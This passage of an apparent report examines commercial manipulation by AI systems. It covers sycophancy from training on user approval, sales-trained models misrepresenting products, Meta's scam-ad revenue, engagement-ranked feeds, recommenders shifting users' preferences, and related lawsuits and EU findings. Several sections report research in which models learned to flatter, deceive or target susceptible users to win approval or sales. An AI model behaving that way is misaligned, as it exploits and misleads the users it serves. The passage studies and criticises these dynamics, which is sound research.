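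The experiment's main limitation is its simulated users. The researchers set them up to reward harmful replies and admit that the conversations about risky actions were unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a weakness in users' feedback, but not how many real people have that weakness.

Some of the missing evidence came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update and said that this training and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Excessive flattery is much milder than encouraging drug use, but it affected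 real users of a commercial product.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested training on approval with live users. They used the heart symbols that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot, partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to return. They rewarded the model for replies likely to earn a heart, as well as for helpfulness and safety. The version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no such reward, and its tone became bubblier, but it scored somewhat worse for helpfulness and safety. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model ended conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The study did not test for manipulation, but it shows that firms have a commercial reason to train on approval and that at least one has tried it.

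Real users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect her values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems received a thumbs up more often than average.

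This supports the assumption behind the 2024 experiment, although Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Their study also doesn't show that training on approval caused the problem. But a firm that trained on such feedback without correcting for it would still reward some of the replies it should most want to avoid.

### The two dangers compared

The table compares typical cases of commercial manipulation and malicious misuse.

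| | Commercial manipulation | Malicious misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | The operator, sometimes for a sponsor | A person who wants to do harm, usually an outsider |
| Whether the operator permits it | It orders, rewards or fails to notice it | It usually forbids it |
| Whether the victim is the operator's customer | Usually, or a user of its free service | Often not |
| Whether it is lawful | Sometimes, and often unclear | Usually not |
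| How the harm is spread | Often small losses among many people | Often large losses for fewer people |
| Which safeguards apply | Different training goals, outside checks, consumer law | Refusals, account bans, identity checks, police work |

The operator's attitude affects how easily employees can stop each kind of harm. An employee who discovers a fraudster on the system can close the account and expect the company's thanks, but one who finds that the company's own assistant misleads customers may have to argue for a fix that lowers sales.

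An operator also starts with advantages that a fraudster has to work for. The scammers whom Gressel and colleagues studied spent weeks winning a stranger's trust, but people come to a firm's chatbot voluntarily and tell it what they need. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers the risk particularly acute when a chatbot is used to make a profit for a technology company while its user is looking for emotional or psychological support.

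The law is inconsistent about whether intent is required. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation in finance has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American rules against deceptive trade practices do not require intent, but the legal scholar Willis, whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that courts still treat it as key evidence. This is a problem when an algorithm has produced the advertisement. Courts also ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, a test that is hard to apply when software has aimed the message at one person at a specific moment.

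Losses from commercial manipulation can be more concentrated than the table suggests. If a system learns to target a susceptible 2% of users, and each of them loses €500, the average loss across all users is €10. A firm that looked only at the average could conclude that its system did little harm.

### The same sales system in three cases

Intention matters less than it first appears when the same sales system is used in different ways. In each of the following cases, a chatbot falsely tells the woman with glasses that the €90 headphones will fit comfortably over them.

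In the first case, a fraudster has rented the chatbot under a false name and takes €90 from a customer for headphones he doesn't have. His plan requires her to lose, because he would make no money if he had to supply them. The firm that runs the chatbot forbids this, so it can close his account and tell the police what it knows.

In the second case, a retailer that does stock the headphones has instructed the chatbot to make the claim. The retailer is now the operator, and it intends to deceive her, so commercial manipulation can be just as deliberate as fraud. But its plan doesn't require her to lose, because it would make the same profit if the headphones suited her. A consumer authority could find evidence of the deception in the retailer's instructions.

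In the third, the retailer has told the chatbot to be truthful but has trained it on sales data, and it has learned that the claim sells headphones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a similar situation by having two small language models write sales pitches for real electronics products. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities compared pairs of pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the pitch that most customers preferred. Another AI model then checked the trained models' pitches against the product descriptions.

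Misrepresentation increased in both models with both training methods, but from a low level. With one method, the share of a Llama model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitches over the original model's about 56% of the time, and real people did so at a similar rate. The paper's abstract pairs the 14% increase with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

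The results do not establish that the false claims produced the extra sales. With one method, a Qwen model's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its success with customers barely changed. Still, the experiment shows that a seller who asks a system to be truthful but rewards it for sales can make it less truthful.

A firm can move from accidental to deliberate manipulation without changing its system. Suppose the retailer's staff notice that customers with glasses keep returning the headphones, trace the returns to the chatbot's claim, and leave the claim in place because total sales are up. They are then knowingly misleading customers, much like the retailer that wrote the instruction.

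The woman reads the same sentence in all three cases, so neither she nor a tester who saw only the chatbot's words could tell which kind of seller she is dealing with. But the remedies differ. Closing an account stops the fraudster, and removing the instruction may stop the dishonest retailer. If the chatbot learned the claim from sales data, the retailer has to check what the chatbot says and change what the training rewards, for example by subtracting refunds from sales. That change would still miss customers who never return the headphones.

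### Scam advertisements on a platform that earns from them

An advertising platform that takes money from fraudsters combines commercial manipulation with malicious misuse. The fraudster misuses the platform, but he is also a sponsor because he pays the operator to show people his message.

A November 2025 Reuters investigation, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

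According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could still advertise but had to pay more. If the estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudsters would be fraudsters, and all 100 could keep advertising. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

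According to the documents, people who clicked on scam advertisements were also likely to see more of them, because Meta's system matched advertisements to users' interests. The system could direct fraudulent advertisements towards people who might fall for them without detecting the fraud. Similarly, the chatbot in the 2024 experiment learned to single out susceptible users based on their responses.

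Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He also said that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that charging suspected fraudsters more was meant to reduce scams by making it harder for them to win advertising auctions. According to Stone, scam reports fell in tests of the higher charges and revenue fell slightly, while users' reports of scam advertisements fell by 58% worldwide over 18 months.

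Reuters' follow-up in December 2025 gives stronger evidence that the amount of fraud depended partly on Meta's choices. Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team helped reduce this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered it to close but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

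American courts are now considering how much of the responsibility belongs to the platform. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta has relied on this law in a suit over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces. The Consumer Federation of America, which is also suing Meta, denies in court papers that the law gives the company "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta has also argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

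Meta has won some of these cases. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a suit over Facebook advertisements created by fraudsters. Another judge dismissed a suit alleging that Meta's AI tools enabled investment scams, because federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). That ruling did not settle whether the tools had helped the fraudsters.

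In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. One of its examples is an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. If a court finds that Meta helped create such ads, the company will find it harder to claim that it was only the place where fraudsters published them.

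The distinction between misuse and commercial manipulation still holds here if it applies to each party's conduct rather than to the scam as a whole. The fraudster sets out to take people's money. The platform decides how certain it must be before it bans him, how much revenue it will give up, and whether its system keeps sending his advertisements to people who click on them. Banning him deals with his conduct, but another fraudster can take his place if the platform's decisions stay the same.

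### Governments that steer citizens

Governments are harder to classify because they may have neither a commercial motive nor a wish to do harm. Opt-out organ donation, for example, steers citizens toward becoming donors, but a government can introduce it openly and to help other people.

A government can be in a similar position to the booking site. Suppose a benefits office trains a chatbot to reduce spending, and the chatbot learns that people give up their claims when it describes the forms as difficult. The office set the aim, and its chatbot misleads the people the office serves, but nobody there has to wish them harm. The danger comes from the conflict between the operator's interests and its users', which can exist even when the operator isn't a business. The claimants may be worse off than the booking site's customers, because they can't take their claims to a rival office.

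Other governments do mean harm, and when they control the system, the usual contrast between a malicious outsider and an operator that means no harm does not apply. Carroll and colleagues mention research on tailoring information to increase or reduce voters' engagement. A ruling party might use a state chatbot in this way to keep its opponents at home on election day.

Who controls an AI system's aim is a separate question from whether their plan depends on harming someone. A fraudster is usually an outsider whose plan depends on harm, while a retailer controls its own system and can profit without harming anyone. A repressive government may both control the system and intend harm. Account bans can't stop such a government, and the law may offer little protection if the government also writes the law.

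## Whether recommender systems serve their users or exploit them

Recommender systems were choosing which posts and videos people saw long before chatbots could hold a conversation, so researchers, regulators and courts have had more time to study them. An operator that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has good reason to train its recommender to keep them there. This can serve users, because people tend to stay with things they like. It exploits them if the system holds their attention in ways they would reject on reflection.

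### How engagement ranking works

Social media feeds mostly rely on engagement ranking. For each item it could show, the system predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways, such as liking the item or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the firm has chosen to reflect how much it values that response. It then adds up the results to get the item's score and ranks the items from highest score to lowest.

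Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of user response, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

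In this invented example, a woman opens her feed, which is run by a firm that assigns a weight of 1 to a like, 4 to a two-minute stay and 10 to a reply.

| Item | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a two-minute stay | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A friend's news | 50% | 6% | 5% | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.3 |
| A political quarrel | 10% | 15% | 30% | 0.1 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.8 |
| A guide to fixing a tap | 20% | 1% | 40% | 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.9 |

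The system ranks the quarrel first and the friend's news last. If someone had asked the woman beforehand, she would have put her friend's news first and the tap second, and left out the quarrel. Every prediction in the table may be accurate, since she is more likely to reply to the quarrel. The mistake is treating a reply as a sign that she is glad to have seen the quarrel.

Different weights could produce the order she would have chosen. If a like counted for 4 and the other responses for 1 each, the friend's news would score 2.11, the guide 1.21 and the quarrel 0.85. But the firm would have to ask her to learn that these weights suit her, and platforms have far more data on what people do than on what they say they want.

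### When more viewing means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host cannot tell from this whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have wanted more.

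In their mathematical model, each user has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self benefits from the session up to a point, after which further items are worth nothing to it. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time it expects to lose to impulse.

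After each video, there is a probability q that the user's reflective self still wants more, so she watches 1/(1 − q) worthwhile videos on average. There is also a probability p that impulse keeps her watching whether or not her reflective self wants more, so once she has had enough, she watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Suppose that a worthwhile video gives her 2 units of benefit and that every video takes up time she could have used to gain 1 unit elsewhere.

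| Chance she still wants more (q) | Chance impulse carries her on (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit to her |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 50% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 95% | 50% | 20 + 1 = 21 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 + 9 = 19 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 10 + 19 = 29 | 10 − 19 = −9 |

Suppose the platform makes a change that raises a user's average session from 11 videos to about 20. Her benefit has doubled if the change found videos she values for longer, but she has lost nearly all of it if the change found videos that are harder to stop watching. The platform's viewing figures look much the same in both cases.

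In the last row, a user who understands herself would stay away, so as p increases, viewing would rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The drop also limits how far a platform can profitably raise p. With these numbers, she quits once p passes about 91%, but a platform that keeps p just below that keeps her watching while she gains almost nothing.

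In the model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it infers their wishes from their behaviour. A firm that sells advertising has a further problem, because correcting this mistake could reduce its revenue.

A sceptic could ask why the reflective self should count as the real one. Someone who watches silly videos for an hour may enjoy it, and her later regret may come more from guilt than from any loss. Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that the reflective self is the real one. How people respond when offered a way to restrain themselves is more persuasive evidence, because they set the standard themselves.

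*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them set daily time limits on their own future use. It reduced their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid them to use the limits. Others were paid to cut down and continued to use these services less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use had been partly habit. Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and his co-authors estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

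The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the effect of the limits does not. Neither measures how much of the problem comes from ranking. A phone also offers messages from friends, notifications and an escape from boredom, and a feed in date order might still be hard to stop using. However, most of the use remained after people could limit it, which fits the defenders' view that users get much of what they want.

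### What people say about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to test the effect of the platform's ranking algorithm. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each participant, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. Because both lists were personal to the user, the comparison separated the algorithm's effect from the user's own choice of whom to follow.

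The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other political side. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's choices to make users happier and less angry, since a pleasant feed should bring people back. Users did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

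When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the plain list's, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the plain list by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

These effects are modest and don't support the claim that engagement ranking simply overrides what people want. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The results for politics are harder to dismiss, because a system that served users' wishes would not pick political tweets they like less than those in an unsorted list.

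Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This part of the study was exploratory, with only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, but it suggests that a feed can follow its users' stated wishes and still leave them with a narrower view of politics.

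### Whether recommenders change people's tastes

A recommender could also raise engagement by changing what its users like. The anxious viewer in the earlier video app example came back the next day because of how a title had made her feel. A lasting change in her tastes would be worth much more to the firm.

Suppose a recommender system shows a man one item a day for ten days. He has a 50% chance of clicking on any item in a varied feed, so that feed would yield five clicks on average. He has only a 30% chance of clicking on a conspiracy video, but three days of them would give him a taste for them and raise that chance to 80%. Ten days of conspiracy videos would therefore yield an average of 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5 clicks. A system that looks only one click ahead would never show him the first conspiracy video, but one that learns to maximise clicks over all ten days would start with them.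 In its records, his frequent clicks by the end would look like satisfaction.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a recommender that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. The recommender learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because they would then respond more to polarising items later.

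A recommender system may learn to change its audience even if it is rewarded only for the next click. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated recommenders that each looked only one step ahead, then added an outer process that compared versions of the system over a longer period and copied the most successful. This process could favour versions that changed their audience, although no single version had an incentive to do so. Platforms do something similar when they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a feed to different users and can compare how many come back.

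In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to detect, before launch, whether a recommender would change its users' tastes in undesirable ways. They trained a model to predict the changes a new recommender would cause, and compared these with the changes expected under recommenders that people already regard as safe. They then penalised the new system when its changes differed too much from the safe ones. In their simulations, systems trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes in undesirable directions, and the penalty reduced this while keeping much of the engagement. In practice, it would be hard to agree on the safe comparison, since everyone's tastes change and any feed will influence them.

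All three results come from simulated users whose tastes the researchers had programmed to change. The results show that the incentive exists and that learning systems can learn to act on it. Nobody has shown that a commercial recommender has learned to alter people's tastes to make them more predictable or profitable. Showing this would require evidence that tastes changed, that the feed caused the change, and that the system chose its recommendations because of the later gain. Outsiders have almost no way to check the last of these.

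Studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These viewers may have already wanted to watch such channels. The findings are a reason for caution about the earlier, widespread belief that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to political extremism.

### Experiments on real feeds

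Experiments that change real people's feeds can at least show whether ranking affects what users think. In the largest, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They gave a random group a feed in date order for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the sites, but the change had no significant effect on political polarisation.

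This result counts against the idea that ranking quickly changes its users, but it does not rule out slower or wider effects. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also influences what people post, and a participant whose feed changed still read posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards. Three months without ranking might also be too short to undo the effects of years of it.

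*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more precise intervention, in which 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved those posts up or down. People who saw fewer of them became warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became cooler by a similar amount. The date-ordered feed that Guess and colleagues tested did not isolate hostile posts in this way, which may be why their experiment found no effect.

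A further experiment suggests that turning a feed algorithm off does not reverse the effects of turning it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Neither switch had a significant effect on polarisation or on which party people supported.

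This result is the closest field evidence comes to showing a lasting change in people's preferences, because a temporary feed changed people's choices and the changes lasted after it ended. It also complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, as they acknowledge, since the accounts people follow may partly reflect earlier recommendations. But the experiment cannot show that X's system changed people's politics in order to increase engagement. The system may have recommended posts that attracted attention and changed opinions as a side effect.

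Philosophers dispute the tests for manipulation, and whether such a side effect qualifies depends on the test. Users did not ask for this influence and probably did not notice it, so some philosophers would count it as hidden influence. It would count as exploitation only if the firm gained from it at the users' expense, and a shift in political opinion isn't obviously a loss to the person whose opinion shifts. Wasted time is easier to count as a loss, and American lawyers have built their cases on compulsive use.

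### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

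Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, which gives a feed no end, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, partly to avoid Section 230's protection for platforms that carry other people's posts. They argued that such features could lead to longer and less intentional use. YouTube replied that it is not a social media platform (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

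Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that KGM was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that neither side can cleanly separate the content from the platform. Autoplay does little harm when each video is one the viewer wants, and a gripping video does less harm when she has to decide to start the next. The combination is what keeps her watching, and the platform chooses both the features and the order of the videos.

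Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to set the verdict aside, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13. Neither company gave its arguments in its notice. The appeals appear to be still pending as of December 2026, and the verdict could be overturned, most likely over Section 230.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million, which Meta said it would appeal. A second Los Angeles trial was due to begin on July 27, but the plaintiff, a 15-year-old from Florida, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without any payment from the company, according to *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin,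 2026).

Meta also appealed to stop the federal cases before trial. In August, a federal appeals court held that it could not yet hear the appeal, because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended a trial and settled claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against the platforms (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

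These large sums are weak evidence about users in general. The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one woman, and a company may settle to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial. The jury also did not have to decide whether engagement ranking exploits people, because the woman's lawyers had avoided arguing about the choice of content.

### The European case against TikTok's feed

European regulators have less need to avoid challenging the recommender itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced the first of three findings against TikTok that year. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender.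 It said that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode". This is much like the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The Commission also accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It found TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A second set of findings, on the protection of minors, followed in July (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

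The third set, published on November 6, concerns ranking. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever kind of video a user interacts with, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the "rabbit holes" that can result when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The recommender alone determines how many similar videos appear in a row, and while one video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, hundreds in a row may not be.

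Officials told journalists that TikTok's own remedies for unwanted videos fail, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. If they are right, this is stronger evidence than long viewing times that the system conflicts with users' wishes, because it goes back to showing users what they have said they don't want.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time, and it has proposed legislation with a similar rule for children's feeds. The results from Milli and colleagues' third feed suggest that this would reduce the amount of angry content in feeds. It might do less for a depressed teenager who says she wants sad videos, since her stated wish and her viewing time would both lead to sad videos.

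TikTok has called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All three sets of findings are preliminary, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Outsiders will find the evidence hard to judge, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

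TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of its users without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone cannot establish what the feed contributed to his death. But comparing millions of users who had the changes with millions who didn't could show how much repeated exposure harms people, if TikTok recorded how they fared and let independent researchers see the results.

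## Whether targeted advertising and pricing exploit their audience

Social media feeds choose ads much as they choose posts, by predicting how each user will respond, but an outside advertiser pays for the response to an ad. An accurate prediction can lead the feed to show a tent to a keen camper, or a worthless remedy to the person most likely to believe in it.

### How an auction picks an advertisement

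An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram first sets the audience, which can be as broad as every adult in the country. It then chooses the result it wants, such as a click or a sale, and how much it will bid for that result. Whenever a user's feed has room for an ad, the eligible ads compete in an automatic auction. Instagram gives each ad a "total value score" based on the bid, the estimated action rate (the predicted chance that this user will respond) and the quality of the ad. A bidding guide from Facebook gives the formula:

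total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

User value is the quality adjustment. It reflects things like whether people hide the ad and what they find after clicking on it.

In an invented example, a company sells a useless joint supplement to anyone over 18 and bids €30 per sale, while a shoe shop bids €10. Most users are unlikely to buy the supplement, but one in twenty would readily believe its claims.

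| Ad | Score for most users | Score for the credulous 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shoes | €10 × 0.6% + 1 cent = 7 cents | 7 cents |
| Supplement | €30 × 0.1% − 1 cent = 2 cents | €30 × 0.5% − 1 cent = 14 cents |

The auction shows most people the shoes and credulous people the supplement. If the platform showed the supplement to users at random, 100,000 showings would produce about 120 sales. Because only credulous people see it, the same number of showings produces 500. The company didn't ask for credulous customers and may not know who they are. The system doesn't need a category for them either, if it can learn from past sales that people with certain habits tend to buy. Meta's *Bidding overview* presents this to advertisers as an advantage, since they win auctions only when they are likely to get the result they want.

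The quality adjustment could prevent this only if the supplement's penalty rose from 1 cent to more than 8 cents. Complaints may never raise it that far, because a buyer who thinks the supplement is working has no reason to complain. The supplement resembles the "glossy" products in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

The arithmetic would be the same for a knee brace that works. A high action rate may mean that a user needs the product or is easily misled, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Without information about what people bought, evidence that a platform finds likely buyers therefore shows only that it sells effectively.

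### Who receives the worst advertisements

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether Facebook narrows an audience that the advertiser has left broad. They spent more than $8,500 on ads and set the same target audience for the ads they compared. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. They also made some images nearly transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still detect the picture. Facebook showed these ads to different audiences depending on the hidden picture, so its automated image analysis was affecting who saw them.

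For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues paid 132 American users to run a browser extension for three months and classified about 32,600 of the ads they saw by hand. They called an ad problematic if it was deceptive, was clickbait, appeared to break Facebook's rules, or concerned a sensitive subject such as gambling or loans. Participants disliked these types most. Problematic ads made up 12% of what the average participant saw, but 36 participants received 80% of the showings of deceptive ads.

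The share of ads that were problematic was about 5 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger participants. Among ads whose advertisers had left the audience at the default of all American adults, the gap was nearly 8 points. Advertisers can't have caused that gap by targeting older people.

This fits the supplement example, but prediction isn't the only possible cause. In the 2019 experiments, the same ad's audience was over 55% male on a very small budget and under 45% male on a large one, apparently because other advertisers were bidding more for women. Older users might see more clickbait because respectable advertisers bid less for their attention. The 2023 panel was also small, and its "sensitive" category included useful savings accounts along with expensive loans. Its results on deceptive ads are the most troubling, since an ad that makes false claims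 takes improper advantage of those it persuades, however it reached them. Similarly, Meta's internal documents on scam advertising described people who clicked on scams being shown more of them.

Users are unlikely to work out why they received such an ad. Platforms usually explain an ad by listing the audience its advertiser chose, and *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) warns that these explanations become less informative as advertisers let AI choose the audience. Someone who asked why she was seeing the supplement ad would learn only that the company wanted to reach adults.

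### Teenagers' moods

Calo worried that firms would learn to approach people at their weakest moments. The best-known evidence that a firm might have done so is a 23-page Facebook document leaked to the newspaper The Australian in 2017. International Business Times UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* reports that the document described spotting "moments when young people need a confidence boost". The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* reports that the document drew on data about 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work, and claimed to identify when they felt stressed, defeated, useless or a failure.

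Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the newspaper's story misleading. The company said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It admitted sharing the research with an advertiser, but said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, and that the research had not gone through the usual review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook until 2017, contradicted this under oath at a Senate hearing in April 2025. She said Facebook told advertisers when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling worthless or helpless, and that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She added in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025) that emotional targeting was widespread throughout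 her years there. Meta has described her memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations about its executives. Her legal dispute with the company is a reason for some caution about her account.

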